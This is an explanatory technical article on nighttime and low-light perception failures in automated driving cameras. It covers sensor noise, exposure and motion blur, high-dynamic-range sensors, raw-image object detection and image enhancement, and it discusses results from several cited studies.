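# Nighttime and low-light perception failures in automated driving

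## How a car's camera forms an image in the dark

Automated driving ranges from emergency brakes that act for a second or two to cars that drive with nobody at the wheel. Partial automation falls between these: the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. Most automated driving systems find other road users with software that reads camera images, often alongside radar or lidar. Engineers call this step perception. A perception failure occurs when the software misses a road user, puts one in the wrong place or reports one that does not exist.

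Darkness causes perception failures because the camera records less of the scene and because what it does record looks unlike most of the software's training images. These two problems need different remedies, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the software works and how a sensor turns light into numbers.

### Boxes, pixels and scores

Most camera perception relies on two kinds of model, detectors and segmenters. A detector draws a box around each object in an image and names the object, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A segmenter assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel.

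To score a predicted box, researchers divide the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). A prediction counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Keeping only the most confident boxes usually gives high precision and low recall, while including less confident ones tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number for each class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of those numbers across classes.

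Many researchers also average over several overlap thresholds, which rewards tightly drawn boxes. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) tested a person detector on dark images and repeated the calculation at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A score of 30 out of 100 on this stricter scale doesn't mean that the detector missed 70% of the people.

The usual score for segmenters is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which applies the same ratio to pixels. Suppose 1,000 pixels in a set of images belong to people. The segmenter labels 600 of them correctly and also labels 200 pixels of road as person. The IoU for the person class is 600 / (1,000 + 200), or 0.5. mIoU is the average IoU over all classes, so people count as much as road even though they fill far fewer pixels. But one pedestrian close to the camera can fill more pixels than a dozen distant ones,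 so a segmenter can miss the distant ones with little effect on its score.

A precision-recall curve covers many confidence thresholds, but a car has to decide whether to brake, so its engineers set one threshold and the software ignores every box that scores below it. If the detector assigns a pedestrian a confidence of 0.8 by day and 0.25 by night, a threshold of 0.3 turns the nighttime detection into a miss, even though the detector put the box in the right place.

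Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, show how much the choice of confidence threshold can matter. They used PEOD, a set of driving recordings from cameras behind a car's windscreen, in which 70% of the test frames are nearly black. On those dark frames, YOLOv8x, a widely used detector that they had trained on PEOD, scored 24.5 mAP out of 100 when they kept every box and 21.3 when they dropped boxes with a confidence under 0.1. For small objects across all lighting conditions, the same cutoff lowered the score from 8.6 to 2.5, so some of the discarded boxes held real road users. The detector's confidence was also generally too low, averaging 0.62 for boxes above the 0.1 cutoff, although 78% of those boxes were correct. Lowering the threshold recovers some of the missed objects but also produces more false alarms, which can make a car brake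 hard for nothing and endanger the traffic behind it.

### From lamp to pixel

At night, an ordinary camera records a pedestrian by the light they reflect from the car's headlamps, street lamps or other traffic. If a headlamp shines with 10,000 candela (the unit of a lamp's intensity in one direction) towards a person 50 metres ahead, the person receives 10,000 / 50², or 4 lux (the unit of light falling on a surface). Because the light spreads out with the square of the distance, a person at 100 metres receives 1 lux. Dark cloth that reflects 5% of the light has a surface brightness of about 0.06 candela per square metre at 50 metres.

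Distance also shrinks the pedestrian's image. Someone twice as far away receives a quarter as much light from the headlamp and covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera collects a sixteenth as much light from that person.

Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, simulated night roads from the physics of lamps, lenses and sensors. They estimate that large regions of such scenes have a luminance of around 1 to 10 candela per square metre. A pixel 1 to 3 micrometres wide, behind a lens with an f-number of about 4, captures only a few dozen photons from these regions in 16 milliseconds. The dark cloth in the example above is at least fifteen times dimmer, so by the same arithmetic each pixel imaging it would collect perhaps two or three photons.

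Most cameras also lose light to the red, green or blue filter over each pixel, which blocks roughly two thirds of the photons that reach it. Some sensors leave one pixel in four clear to recover some of that light. When Liu and colleagues compared the two layouts in simulation, the clear pixels gave a visibly cleaner picture but raised a detector's score for cars only from 32 to 35, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

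A measurement standard from the European Machine Vision Association, EMVA (2021), describes what happens inside the pixel. Photons strike the pixel during the exposure time, the period when the sensor collects light for one frame. Some of them release electrons in the silicon, and the fraction that do is called the quantum efficiency. The electronics convert the accumulated charge to a voltage, amplify it and turn it into a whole number. The unprocessed numbers from all the pixels make up the raw image.

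Noise enters at two main points. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average will collect 92 in one frame and 109 in the next. This is shot noise, and no engineering removes it, because it belongs to the light itself. Its variance equals the average number of electrons, so its typical size is the square root of that number. The sensor's electronics then add an error of their own, the read noise, which is the same size in bright and dark pixels. A third and usually smaller contribution is dark current, electrons that heat frees in the silicon without any light. Variances add, which gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

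SNR = S / √(S + D + r²)

Here S is the number of signal electrons, D is the number of dark-current electrons, and r is the read noise in electrons. EMVA's version adds a small term for rounding to whole numbers.

For short exposures D is often small enough to ignore. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, leave it out of their model of a driving camera on the grounds that exposures last far less than a second and the camera works at room temperature. The second condition doesn't always hold behind a windscreen in summer. With D at 0 and a read noise of 2 electrons, the formula gives these values:

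| Signal electrons | Noise (electrons) | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

When the light captured by a pixel falls a thousandfold, from 10,000 electrons to 10, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) falls by a factor of 37. In bright pixels the SNR is proportional to the square root of the light, but in very dark ones read noise dominates and the SNR is proportional to the light itself. Lower read noise therefore helps mainly in the dark. Raising it from 2 electrons to 5 makes no visible difference at 10,000 electrons, but at 10 electrons it cuts the SNR from 2.7 to 1.7.

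Raising a camera's gain in the dark brightens the picture but multiplies signal and noise alike, so it barely improves the signal-to-noise ratio of a dim pixel. In EMVA's equation for that ratio, gain cancels out except in the small rounding term.

To find a person, a detector needs contrast between the person and the background. If a coat yields 10 electrons per pixel and the road behind it yields 12, the difference is 2 electrons, but the noise in that difference is about 5.5, so no single pair of pixels shows where the coat ends. Averaged over a thousand pixels, the difference is clear because random errors partly cancel. This is partly why detectors tend to get worse gradually as light decreases rather than fail all at once, and why a large dim figure is easier to find than a small one.

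### Exposure time and motion

A camera can collect more photons in the dark by using a longer exposure. Doubling the exposure time doubles S, but it also doubles the distance that everything in view moves during the exposure, which blurs the image.

For an object moving sideways, the length of the smear is:

blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × sideways speed × exposure time / distance

The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one pixel, so a 6-millimetre lens with 3-micrometre pixels has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) uses the same relation and notes that blur is greatest when motion is parallel to the image plane.

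Suppose a person walks across the road at 1.4 metres per second, 20 metres from a camera with that 2,000-pixel focal length and an exposure of 30 milliseconds. The blur is 2,000 × 1.4 × 0.03 / 20, or about 4 pixels, which is tolerable because the person is about 50 pixels wide at that range. The blur is worse when the car itself turns, because the whole scene sweeps across the sensor. At 10 degrees (0.17 radians) per second, the blur near the middle of the image is 2,000 × 0.17 × 0.03, or about 10 pixels, whatever the distance. A person 80 metres away is only about 12 pixels wide, so the blur is nearly as wide as the person.

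Objects also smear when the car drives straight ahead, because they move outwards in the image as the car approaches them. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a stationary pedestrian 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side smears by about 9 pixels in the same 30 milliseconds.

*Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) used four identical cameras, stacked and triggered together, to capture the same scene at four different exposure times. The short exposures were severely noisy, and the long ones blurred moving objects. Object detection on any single exposure gave several false positives and inaccurate bounding boxes.

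Yan and colleagues tested how noise and blur affect a driving detector by adding simulated versions of both to images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings. A standard camera, paired with software trained to set its exposure to help the detector, scored 31.6 mAP at ordinary noise and blur, 27.2 with twenty times the noise and 26.9 with four times the blur. The software tended to lengthen exposures to reduce noise without accounting for the resulting blur, because its training gave it no way to learn how blur affected the score. A version whose training included that effect, and which could also choose the sensor, scored 33.1, 31.9 and 31.7 under the same three conditions. Under strong blur, it shortened the exposure, raised the gain and chose larger pixels, which gather more light but capture less fine detail. Because the noise and blur were simulated and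 the test set had only 550 images, the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Still, the results suggest that a fair part of the loss comes from poor choices of exposure and sensor, which a car maker can change.

The pattern also appears in real recordings. Feng and Zhou measured how fast each object in PEOD moved across the image. Among medium-sized objects in dark frames, the detector found 43% of those that hardly moved and 19% of those that moved more than 20 pixels between frames. They repeated the test with an event camera, which has no fixed exposure time and whose pixels each report changes in brightness as they happen. The share then fell only from 66% to 60%. Motion blur from long exposures probably explains the difference.

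### A headlamp and a dark coat in one frame

Night scenes are dark with very bright things in them. A pixel can hold only so many electrons, a limit called the full well, and beyond that it records plain white whatever the light does. The ratio between the brightest and darkest light that a sensor can record in one frame is its dynamic range, usually in decibels:

dynamic range = 20 log₁₀ (full well / noise floor)

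A full well of 10,000 electrons over a noise floor of 2 gives a dynamic range of 5,000, or about 74 decibels. The slightly stricter EMVA definition uses the signal at which the SNR equals 1 as the lower limit. With this read noise, that signal is about 2.6 electrons, which reduces the range to 72 decibels.

According to Liu and colleagues, headlamps, street lamps and traffic lights can be 100,000 times (100 decibels) brighter than dark areas near them. A sensor whose pixels hold 10,000 electrons cannot record both extremes in a single exposure. If the exposure is short enough that the lamp only just fills a pixel, a coat 100,000 times dimmer produces a tenth of an electron, which is too little to detect. If the exposure is long enough for the coat to produce 10 electrons, the lamp produces a million, 100 times what the pixel can hold.

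The lens worsens the problem by scattering some of the lamp's light over the rest of the image, an effect called veiling glare. Liu and colleagues photographed a night road with a phone at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds and reproduced the series in their simulation. Two riders, one on a bicycle and one on a motorcycle, became more visible as the exposure lengthened, but at the longest exposure, flare from the headlights behind them spread and hid much of both riders.

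A camera can capture both dark shadows and bright lamps by taking two or more exposures in quick succession and merging them, using the longer exposures for the shadows and the shorter ones for the lamps. *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko and colleagues, 2020) describes a car sensor whose pixels can each hold 140,000 electrons, giving it a dynamic range of 97 decibels in a single exposure. Adding a second exposure, 126 times shorter, raises the range to 120 decibels.

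The two exposures capture slightly different moments, however. A cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second moves 8 centimetres in 16 milliseconds, so the merged image can show a faint second copy of the cyclist. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) calls this ghosting an open problem for merged exposures and adds that camera movement blurs the result. It proposes giving different blocks of the sensor different exposure times within one shot. A very short exposure can also fall between the pulses of an LED lamp, making a lit signal look dark.

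Split-pixel sensors avoid the time gap because each pixel has a large and a small light-sensitive area that collect light at the same time. In the design that Liu and colleagues simulated, the small area was 100 times less sensitive than the large one, and the sensor read the large one twice, at high and at low gain. Where the large area saturated, the software used the small one's reading instead. In their example, the motorcyclist in front of the headlamp became visible again, and a deer in the dark verge stayed visible.

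Across all 2,000 scenes, the gain was slight. The detection score rose from 22.4 to 24.4 for people and stayed at 39 for cars. Liu and colleagues do not consider either result a significant improvement, and they argue that an average hides the cases where the design matters. That's plausible, since few frames have a person in front of a lamp. But their evidence is two hand-picked scenes, and they don't report how often such scenes affect whether something is detected.

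In both kinds of sensor, the SNR drops suddenly at the brightness where the sensor switches from one reading to the next, because just above that level the image relies on an exposure or a light-sensitive area that has collected far fewer electrons. The drop therefore occurs in a part of the picture that is not dark. Heat makes it worse. In the sensor that Oh and colleagues describe, the lowest SNR at the switch fell from 32 decibels at 25 °C to 25 decibels at 100 °C, or from a ratio of about 40 to about 18. onsemi, a chip maker that sells a competing design, reports that at temperatures above 80 °C split-pixel sensors often fall well below 25 decibels, and that light striking the two areas at an angle shifts the colours. onsemi has a commercial reason to emphasise these faults, but the first is roughly what one would expect from dark current.

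Exposure control also takes time to react. Feng and Zhou simulated a vehicle leaving a work tunnel for a sunlit yard. As the exit filled the view, 35% of the ordinary camera's pixels saturated, and the automatic exposure needed about another 0.4 seconds to recover. A car moving at 25 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time. In the worst frame, the detector missed all three vehicles.

None of these devices removes the conflict between sharpness, noise, shadow detail and bright detail that *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026), a review of the field, describes for cameras on fast vehicles. The review favours using the longest exposure that doesn't blur, then correcting the noise and shadows in software, preferably on raw images. Ordinary processing is tuned to human eyes. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ILLRAW* that its noise removal can erase fine structure in dark areas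 before a detector receives the image.

### Images unlike the training data

The second source of failure is the training data, and it would remain even with a perfect sensor. Detectors and segmenters learn from labelled examples, most of which show daylight. At night, a car may appear as two white discs and a glow on the road, and dipped headlights can light only a pedestrian's legs. The image may contain all the light needed to recognise the object, but in a pattern that rarely appears in the training data.

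Feng and Zhou's results roughly separate the two causes. YOLOv8x, trained only on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, scored 37.8 on well-lit frames from PEOD and 9.0 on dark ones. After they trained it further on PEOD's own images, the well-lit score rose about 2 points, to 39.7, and the dark score rose about 12, to 21.3. The dark frames contained no more light than before, so unfamiliarity must account for most of those 12 points. However, the score on overexposed frames fell from 37.8 to 23.8, possibly because the training set contained few of them.

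An 18-point gap remained between dark and well-lit frames. Part of it is due to lost information, and part may be because the dark frames show different and harder scenes. To control for scene differences, Feng and Zhou digitally darkened six of the brighter sequences, halving the light step by step and recomputing the noise for a sensor with a full well of 10,000 electrons and a read noise of 5 electrons. The objects, positions and labels stayed the same. The trained detector kept 87% of its score after three halvings, 36% after six and 18% after seven. PEOD's real night frames are roughly a hundred times darker than its well-lit ones, which is between six and seven halvings.

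On the real night frames, the detector kept about 54% of its well-lit score, more than it did in the simulation. Feng and Zhou suggest that this is because the real camera could lengthen its exposure further than their model allowed, and because lamps in night scenes make vehicles easier to find. The simulation therefore probably overstates the loss at a given darkness. Even so, the simulated detector had trained largely on night images and still lost most of its score when only the light changed. More training of the same kind would not recover the missing photons.

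Test sets tend to have the same gap as training sets, which makes the problem easy to overlook. Pais and colleagues used a test set with 9,650 labelled appearances of people. Fewer than 100 of these average under 100 electrons per pixel, a level where the SNR is still close to 10. A detector could fail on nearly all the people darker than that with little effect on its overall score.

Lidar and radar avoid much of this problem because they supply their own illumination. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, and radar does something similar with radio waves. Darkness does not weaken either signal, and at night lidar is free of interference from sunlight. Their other limits are the same day and night. Dark clothing can reflect little laser light back to the sensor, a pedestrian produces a much weaker radar echo than a car, and radar resolves shapes coarsely. Neither sensor can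 detect the colour of a traffic light. Where a system relies on its camera to identify objects, the other sensors may still detect something in the road at night and measure its distance and perhaps its speed, without determining whether it is a person.

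## Detecting people as the light falls

Most test sets can't isolate the effect of light on detection, because their darker photographs also show different scenes. In May 2026, Pais and colleagues avoided this problem by darkening the same well-lit photographs of people to 27 levels. They tested one detector, a Cascade R-CNN, which proposes boxes and then refines them in stages. It had been trained on raw images from AODRaw, a collection of photographs taken in varied light and weather, so it was better prepared for the dark than most detectors.

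Before darkening any images, they scored the detector on AODRaw's real test photographs, sorting the people into ten groups by the average number of electrons per pixel. The score hardly changed across the groups, staying between 28 and 35 mAP out of 100. It was 32 for people at 3 to 34 electrons and 28 for those above 5,000.

That flat line doesn't rule out a sharp drop in detection near 3 electrons, because the darkest group combines results across a tenfold range of light. The number of dark examples is also unclear. According to the paper's text, fewer than 100 people fall below 100 electrons, but its results table places three of the ten groups there, each with about 500 correctly detected people.

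In these photographs, a person's size in the image affected the detector's score far more than the light did. The detector scored 11 on the people who appeared smallest, whose boxes cover less than about 14,500 pixels, and 57 on those who appeared largest. A driving camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels gives a pedestrian 20 metres away a box of about 50 by 170 pixels, an area of 8,500 pixels. Anyone more than about 15 metres from such a camera would fall in the smallest group.

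### Removing electrons from a photograph

Dividing every pixel value in a photograph by 100 darkens it but leaves far too little noise for a realistic low-light image. A pixel that collected 1,000 electrons has shot noise of about 32. Division reduces these values to 10 and about 0.3, but a real pixel that collects 10 electrons has noise of about 3.

Pais and colleagues therefore worked in electrons. They describe each raw value as

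raw value = gain × electrons + black level + read noise

where the black level is the value that the sensor gives in total darkness. They inverted this relation to estimate the electrons in every pixel, thinned them out so that the remainder had the noise of a genuinely dark exposure, and converted the result back to raw values. They did this with the 500 best-lit people who passed a filter for badly cropped figures. The people, their sizes and their labels stayed the same at every light level.

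They ran the experiment once with the gain fixed and once with the gain raised in step with the loss of light, as a camera on automatic settings would do.

| Electrons per pixel | mAP, gain fixed | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 6,969 | 30 | 29 |
| 965 | 29 | 29 |
| 101 | 23 | 28 |
| 25 | 15 | 27 |
| 14 | 10 | 26 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |

With the gain fixed, the score falls by only about a quarter as the light drops seventyfold, to 101 electrons per pixel, but then it falls steeply. It is down by half at 25 electrons and by nine tenths at 8, and below 3.5 the detector finds no one. With the gain raised, the score is still 19 at 2 electrons per pixel, a little over a third below its level in good light.

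Gain multiplies signal and noise alike, so the two versions hold much the same information. Most of the sudden failure is probably because the detector was not trained on images with such low values. Some of it may be a real loss of information, because at low gain a single step in the sensor's output can represent several electrons, and rounding hides smaller differences. The slow decline in the right-hand column is a better guide to how much having fewer photons impairs detection.

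It is probably an optimistic guide for cars. At 2 electrons per pixel, a person who fills 50,000 pixels still produces a signal of 100,000 electrons, and the detector can average over all of them. A pedestrian 80 metres from the driving camera described above fills about 500 pixels and produces only 1,000. Smaller objects may partly explain why Feng and Zhou's detector lost most of its score in a similar simulation on driving footage. Pais and colleagues ignored every box with a confidence below 0.5, so part of the decline they measured may be falling confidence in boxes that were still in the right place.

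To check the simulation against real darkness, they paired people in well-lit photographs with people of similar size in low-light ones. They then darkened each well-lit photograph until its electrons and gain matched those of its partner. Over three runs of 500 pairs, the simulated images scored 31 and the real ones 30, a difference within the variation between runs. Images darkened without the proper noise scored 33, and images with neither proper noise nor adjusted gain scored 26. At a stricter overlap threshold of 0.75, the gap widened to 29 for the simulated images and 24 for the real ones, perhaps because people who label dark photographs draw the boxes less exactly.

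This supports the method over the range where real low-light photographs exist. The check is not very sensitive, since a simulation without noise came within 3 points of the real score. It also provides little evidence about the lowest light levels. The darkened pictures still show daytime scenes, without headlamps, glare or motion blur.

### What ordinary processing discards

A change of gain can reduce a detector's score to zero, so the processing between the sensor and the detector may matter too. Each pixel records only one colour, so the camera's image processor first estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. This step, called demosaicing, also spreads noise from each pixel to its neighbours. Denoising then smooths the picture and can remove faint edges. A tone curve brightens the shadows and compresses the highlights, so pixel values are no longer proportional to light. Finally,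 the processor rounds each colour value to 8 bits, or 256 levels, and often compresses the file, which loses more fine detail.

Rounding does the most harm in scenes with a wide range of light. Suppose a sensor with 24-bit output, about 16.8 million levels, records a dark coat 100,000 times dimmer than the brightest lamp in view. The coat has a value of 168, and a road surface 20% brighter has a value of 201. A common tone curve divides each value by the maximum and raises the result to the power 1/2.2. After this curve and rounding to 8 bits, the coat and the road both have a value of 1. This removes the edge between them, even if averaging over many pixels would have revealed it in the raw image. Processors can lose less by adapting the curve to the scene, but they must still fit everything into 256 levels.

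In *Toward RAW Object Detection*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a detector performed far worse at night on raw images fed to it directly than on processed ones. They recorded about 25,000 frames of urban driving, some 14,000 of them at night, with a Sony car sensor that merges four 12-bit readings into one 24-bit image. They labelled 237,000 pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles and called the dataset ROD. On night frames, a small YOLOX detector scored 50.3 mAP with the 8-bit output of a commercial automotive processor and 1.7 with raw images that had no tone curve. By day the scores were 52.1 and 34.6. In a raw night image, nearly all the pixels are close to zero while a few lamps take up the rest of the scale, and the detector learned almost nothing from such images.

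They then removed processing steps one by one, using daytime frames:

| Processing | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3 |
| Tone curve only | 51.7 |
| Everything except the tone curve | 35.2 |
| Everything | 53.3 |

The tone curve accounts for nearly all of the improvement in detection. Adding demosaicing, white balance, denoising and compression gains less than 2 more points. So if raw data gives a detector an advantage, it probably comes from being able to choose a better curve before any rounding.

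Xu, Chen and colleagues propose a small network that computes the exponent of one curve for each image, along with a second curve that varies from pixel to pixel. Both are trained to reduce the detector's error. At night the method scored 54.2, about 4 points above the automotive processor and 3 above a fixed tone curve applied to raw images. By day its lead over the processor grew to nearly 7 points. Two much larger networks, which convert raw images into finished pictures, scored only 33.6 and 37.5 at night and needed over two thousand times as much computation.

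### Training the image processor with the detector

Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Dark-ISP*, rebuilt more of the camera's processing as steps that training can adjust. The input at each location is four raw numbers: one red, two green and one blue. A conventional processor scales each of them to correct for the colour of the lighting, averages the two greens, and mixes the three resulting colours to suit human eyes. Each operation multiplies the numbers by a matrix, so a single matrix of 12 numbers can do all three:

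P = C · B · W

W is the white balance, B merges the green channels, and C corrects the colour. Cameras keep these values largely fixed. Dark-ISP makes P trainable and adds two corrections computed from the image, one for the whole frame and one for each pixel.

The tone curve comes next. It is a weighted sum of fixed polynomials up to the eighth power:

output = C₀ + C₁f₁(x) + C₂f₂(x) + … + C₈f₈(x)

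Each polynomial from f₁ to f₈ runs from 0 to 1, and the higher ones stretch dark values and compress bright ones. A small network computes the nine weights separately for each pixel, so a dark doorway can be brightened more than the lit window beside it.

The last component, called Self-Boost, applies only during training. The detector's error signal reaches the colour matrix after passing through the tone curve and the detector itself, so it gives the matrix only indirect guidance. Guo and colleagues calculate the single matrix that would best convert the raw image directly into the finished one, by least squares, and penalise the trainable matrix when its rows point in a different direction:

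total loss = detection loss + 0.01 × Σ(1 − cosine of the angle between matching rows)

This needs no well-lit copy of the scene, which would be expensive to collect.

On LOD, a set of low-light photographs, the first two components together scored 68.7, and adding Self-Boost raised this to 70.4. The largest gain came from keeping the extra levels in the raw data. With conventional processing, the same detector scored 59.1 on 8-bit images and 67.3 on full-depth raw data. Dark-ISP's learned processing added about 3 more points.

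Raw images vary more from camera to camera than finished pictures do. *RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, May 2026) shows that a raw detector's score drops sharply when the exposure, the colour of the light or the bit depth differs from its training data, which agrees with what Pais and colleagues found for gain. RAWild replaces the free polynomials with a tightly constrained curve for each colour, because an unconstrained one can crush dark tones or even reverse their order. It then adjusts colour locally with a coarse grid of small matrices that depend on both position and brightness. A summary of the image's distribution of pixel values guides both steps, so one network can train on several cameras at once. On a mixture of images from four cameras, RAWild scored 35.3 against 26.0 for Dark-ISP, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

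ILLRAW, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, skips the intermediate picture and replaces the detector's first layer with one designed for raw data. The new layer estimates how bright each region is, extracts one set of features guided by the green pixels and another guided by the red and blue, and blends the two sets according to brightness. Wang and colleagues reason that green pixels usually record higher values and so retain more information in the dark, while red and blue pixels saturate later near lamps. On a desktop graphics card, the change slows the detector only from 40.8 to 38.1 frames per second.

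### Low-light photographs and driving footage

How well these results apply to cars depends on the test images. *FreqAdapt* (2026), another raw detection method, describes three of the image collections, of which only ROD was recorded from a car.

| Collection | Images | Scenes | Includes people as a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOD | 2,230 | Low light, indoors and outdoors | No |
| NOD | 7,200 | Low light, outdoors | Yes |
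| AODRaw | 7,785 | Indoors and outdoors, nine light and weather conditions | Yes |
| ROD | 25,207 | Urban driving, day and night | Yes |

LOD, the most common of the four benchmarks for this work, covers bicycles, motorcycles, cars, buses, chairs, dining tables, bottles and televisions, but not people. A higher score on it is therefore not evidence of better pedestrian detection. ROD is far more relevant, but the public version is smaller than the original. According to *SimROD* (2025), the public version has 16,089 images and five classes instead of six, and the original split into training and test images is no longer usable. Later scores on ROD are therefore not comparable with those from 2023.

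The next table compares each new method with ordinary processing in the same study. The scores use different overlap thresholds, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. ResNet-50 and Swin are backbones, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image. Swin is the newer design.

| Method | Test images | Ordinary processing | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-ISP | LOD, ResNet-50 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
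| Dark-ISP | NOD, Sony camera | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| Dark-ISP | NOD, Nikon camera | 27.4 | 29.9 |
| RAWild | LOD, ResNet-50 | 58.8 | 69.1 |
| RAWild | LOD, Swin | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| RAWild | ROD, ResNet-50 | 41.8 | 55.4 |
| RAWild | ROD, Swin | 48.9 | 51.9 |
| ILLRAW | LOD, ResNet-50 | 59.4 | 62.3 |
| ILLRAW | AODRaw low-light images, Cascade R-CNN | 16.1 | 20.9 |

Most of the gains are between 2 and 5 points. RAWild's gain on driving footage is nearly 14 points with ResNet-50 but only 3 with Swin, and its gain on LOD disappears with Swin. A better backbone seems to make up for much of what the ordinary processing gets wrong.

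The gains also depend on who runs the test. When Liu, Chang and colleagues retrained Dark-ISP on LOD, it scored 55.6, which was below ordinary processing and nearly 15 points below the published figure. Both tests used a RetinaNet detector with the same backbone. When Wang and colleagues tested the method that Xu, Chen and colleagues designed for ROD, it also did worse than ordinary pictures on LOD, scoring 54.2 against 59.4. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. It's safer to conclude that full-depth data with a suitable tone curve raises scores by a few points than to rank the methods.

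Raw detectors also have less training data. *RAWDet-7* (2026), which merges four existing collections, has about 32,000 images, while detectors for ordinary pictures usually start from a backbone trained on more than a million photographs. *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2025), which introduced AODRaw, reports that starting from such a backbone limits a raw detector's performance. Training the backbone on raw images instead is harder because of the camera noise, so the paper uses a model trained on ordinary pictures to guide the raw one.

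### Brightening the picture first

A simpler remedy is to enhance the dark image before passing it to an existing detector, which requires no change to the camera or detector. To train an enhancer well, researchers want pictures of the same scene by day and by night, but they can't get them on public roads because the traffic changes and no driver follows exactly the same path twice.

Wang, Yang and colleagues solved this in *DarkDriving* (March 2026), using a 69-acre test track at Chang'an University in China. A person first drove each route at about 9 miles per hour, slowly enough to avoid motion blur. The car then drove the recorded route by itself, once by day and once by night, finding its position by matching lidar scans to a detailed map of the track. Parked cars stayed in place between the two runs. Software paired each daytime frame with the night frame taken from the nearest position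 and rejected pairs taken more than 5 centimetres apart. Four people then removed pairs in which something had moved or the alignment had slipped, leaving 9,538 of 13,811 pairs.

They trained several enhancers on the pairs and measured how close each output came to the daytime photograph, mainly using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared difference between pixels falls. They then ran two versions of YOLOv11, a standard detector, on the outputs. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other was trained further on daytime images from the track. The detection scores below are for cars, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

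| Input | PSNR (decibels) | Everyday photographs | Plus daytime track images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original night image | 6.6 | 31.6 | 16.6 |
| LLFormer | 23.0 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Retinexformer | 23.7 | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| SNR-Aware | 28.6 | 36.3 | 55.0 |

LLFormer and Retinexformer made the images much closer to daylight but roughly halved the first detector's score. Only SNR-Aware raised the score, by less than 5 points. Two enhancers trained without paired day and night images also lowered it slightly, to 30.9 and 29.1.

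The jump from 16.6 to 55.0 in the last column is harder to interpret. Training on daytime track images had made the detector much worse at night, so part of the gain came from reversing that decline. The researchers also split each pair of drives at random into training and test images, so the enhancer had probably been trained on daylight images of the same roads and parked cars. The night images are labelled too, but there is no result for the obvious alternative, a detector trained directly on them. The dataset has no labelled pedestrians, so it can't show whether enhancement helps a car detect people.

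Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested 3D detection, in which the software locates each object in space. They used night recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and detectors trained only on its daytime recordings. Enhancing the front camera's images with SNR-Aware raised the score of a camera-only detector from 13.4 to 14.8, and that of a detector using cameras and radar from 43.5 to 48.1. LightTheNight, an enhancer trained on nuScenes itself, reached 17.6 and 48.5 but worsened the camera-only detector's estimates of which way objects were facing. Without enhancement, the detector with radar scored about 30 points higher than the camera-only one, a far larger difference than any gain from enhancement, though the two detectors also differ in design.

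### Why a better picture may not help

A measure such as PSNR averages over the whole image. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, a car 50 pixels square covers about 1% of the area, so an enhancer can blur the car into the road and still score well if it reproduces the sky and tarmac accurately. People judge images in a similar way and tend to prefer smooth ones, but smoothing can remove the weak edges that a detector uses. Guo and colleagues saw this when they ran a separate denoising network before detection. The detection score on NOD's Nikon images fell from 27.4 with ordinary processing to 22.2.

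Processing that lowers an image's measured quality can also make it easier for a classifier to recognise. *Dirty Pixels* (2017) was an early study that trained the image processing and the classifier together, using simulated dark and blurred images. The resulting pictures had sharper detail but more noise and artefacts, and they scored poorly on PSNR. The classifier recognised them correctly, although it had failed on conventionally denoised versions.

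There is also a limit that no enhancer can pass. Let y be what is in the scene, x the raw image and z any processed version of x. The data processing inequality states that

I(z, y) ≤ I(x, y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can preserve what the raw image reveals about the scene or lose some of it, but it can't add to it. Brightening an image twentyfold multiplies a 2-electron difference between a coat and the road by 20, but it does the same to the noise that hides it. In deeper shadow there may be nothing to brighten: a pixel that collects a tenth of an electron on average collects none at all in about 90% of frames.

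Turgeman and Tirer (2025) point out in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that the inequality rules out a benefit from enhancement only for an ideal classifier, one that already makes the best possible use of its input. Real classifiers learn from limited examples. For a simple two-class problem, they prove that some form of preprocessing improves accuracy for any finite training set. The preprocessing they construct keeps the direction that separates the classes and discards much of the irrelevant variation, so the classifier has less to learn. They also note that processing should help when it makes test images more like the training images. SNR-Aware probably helped a detector trained on daylight images in this second way, and a detector trained on night images would need that help less.

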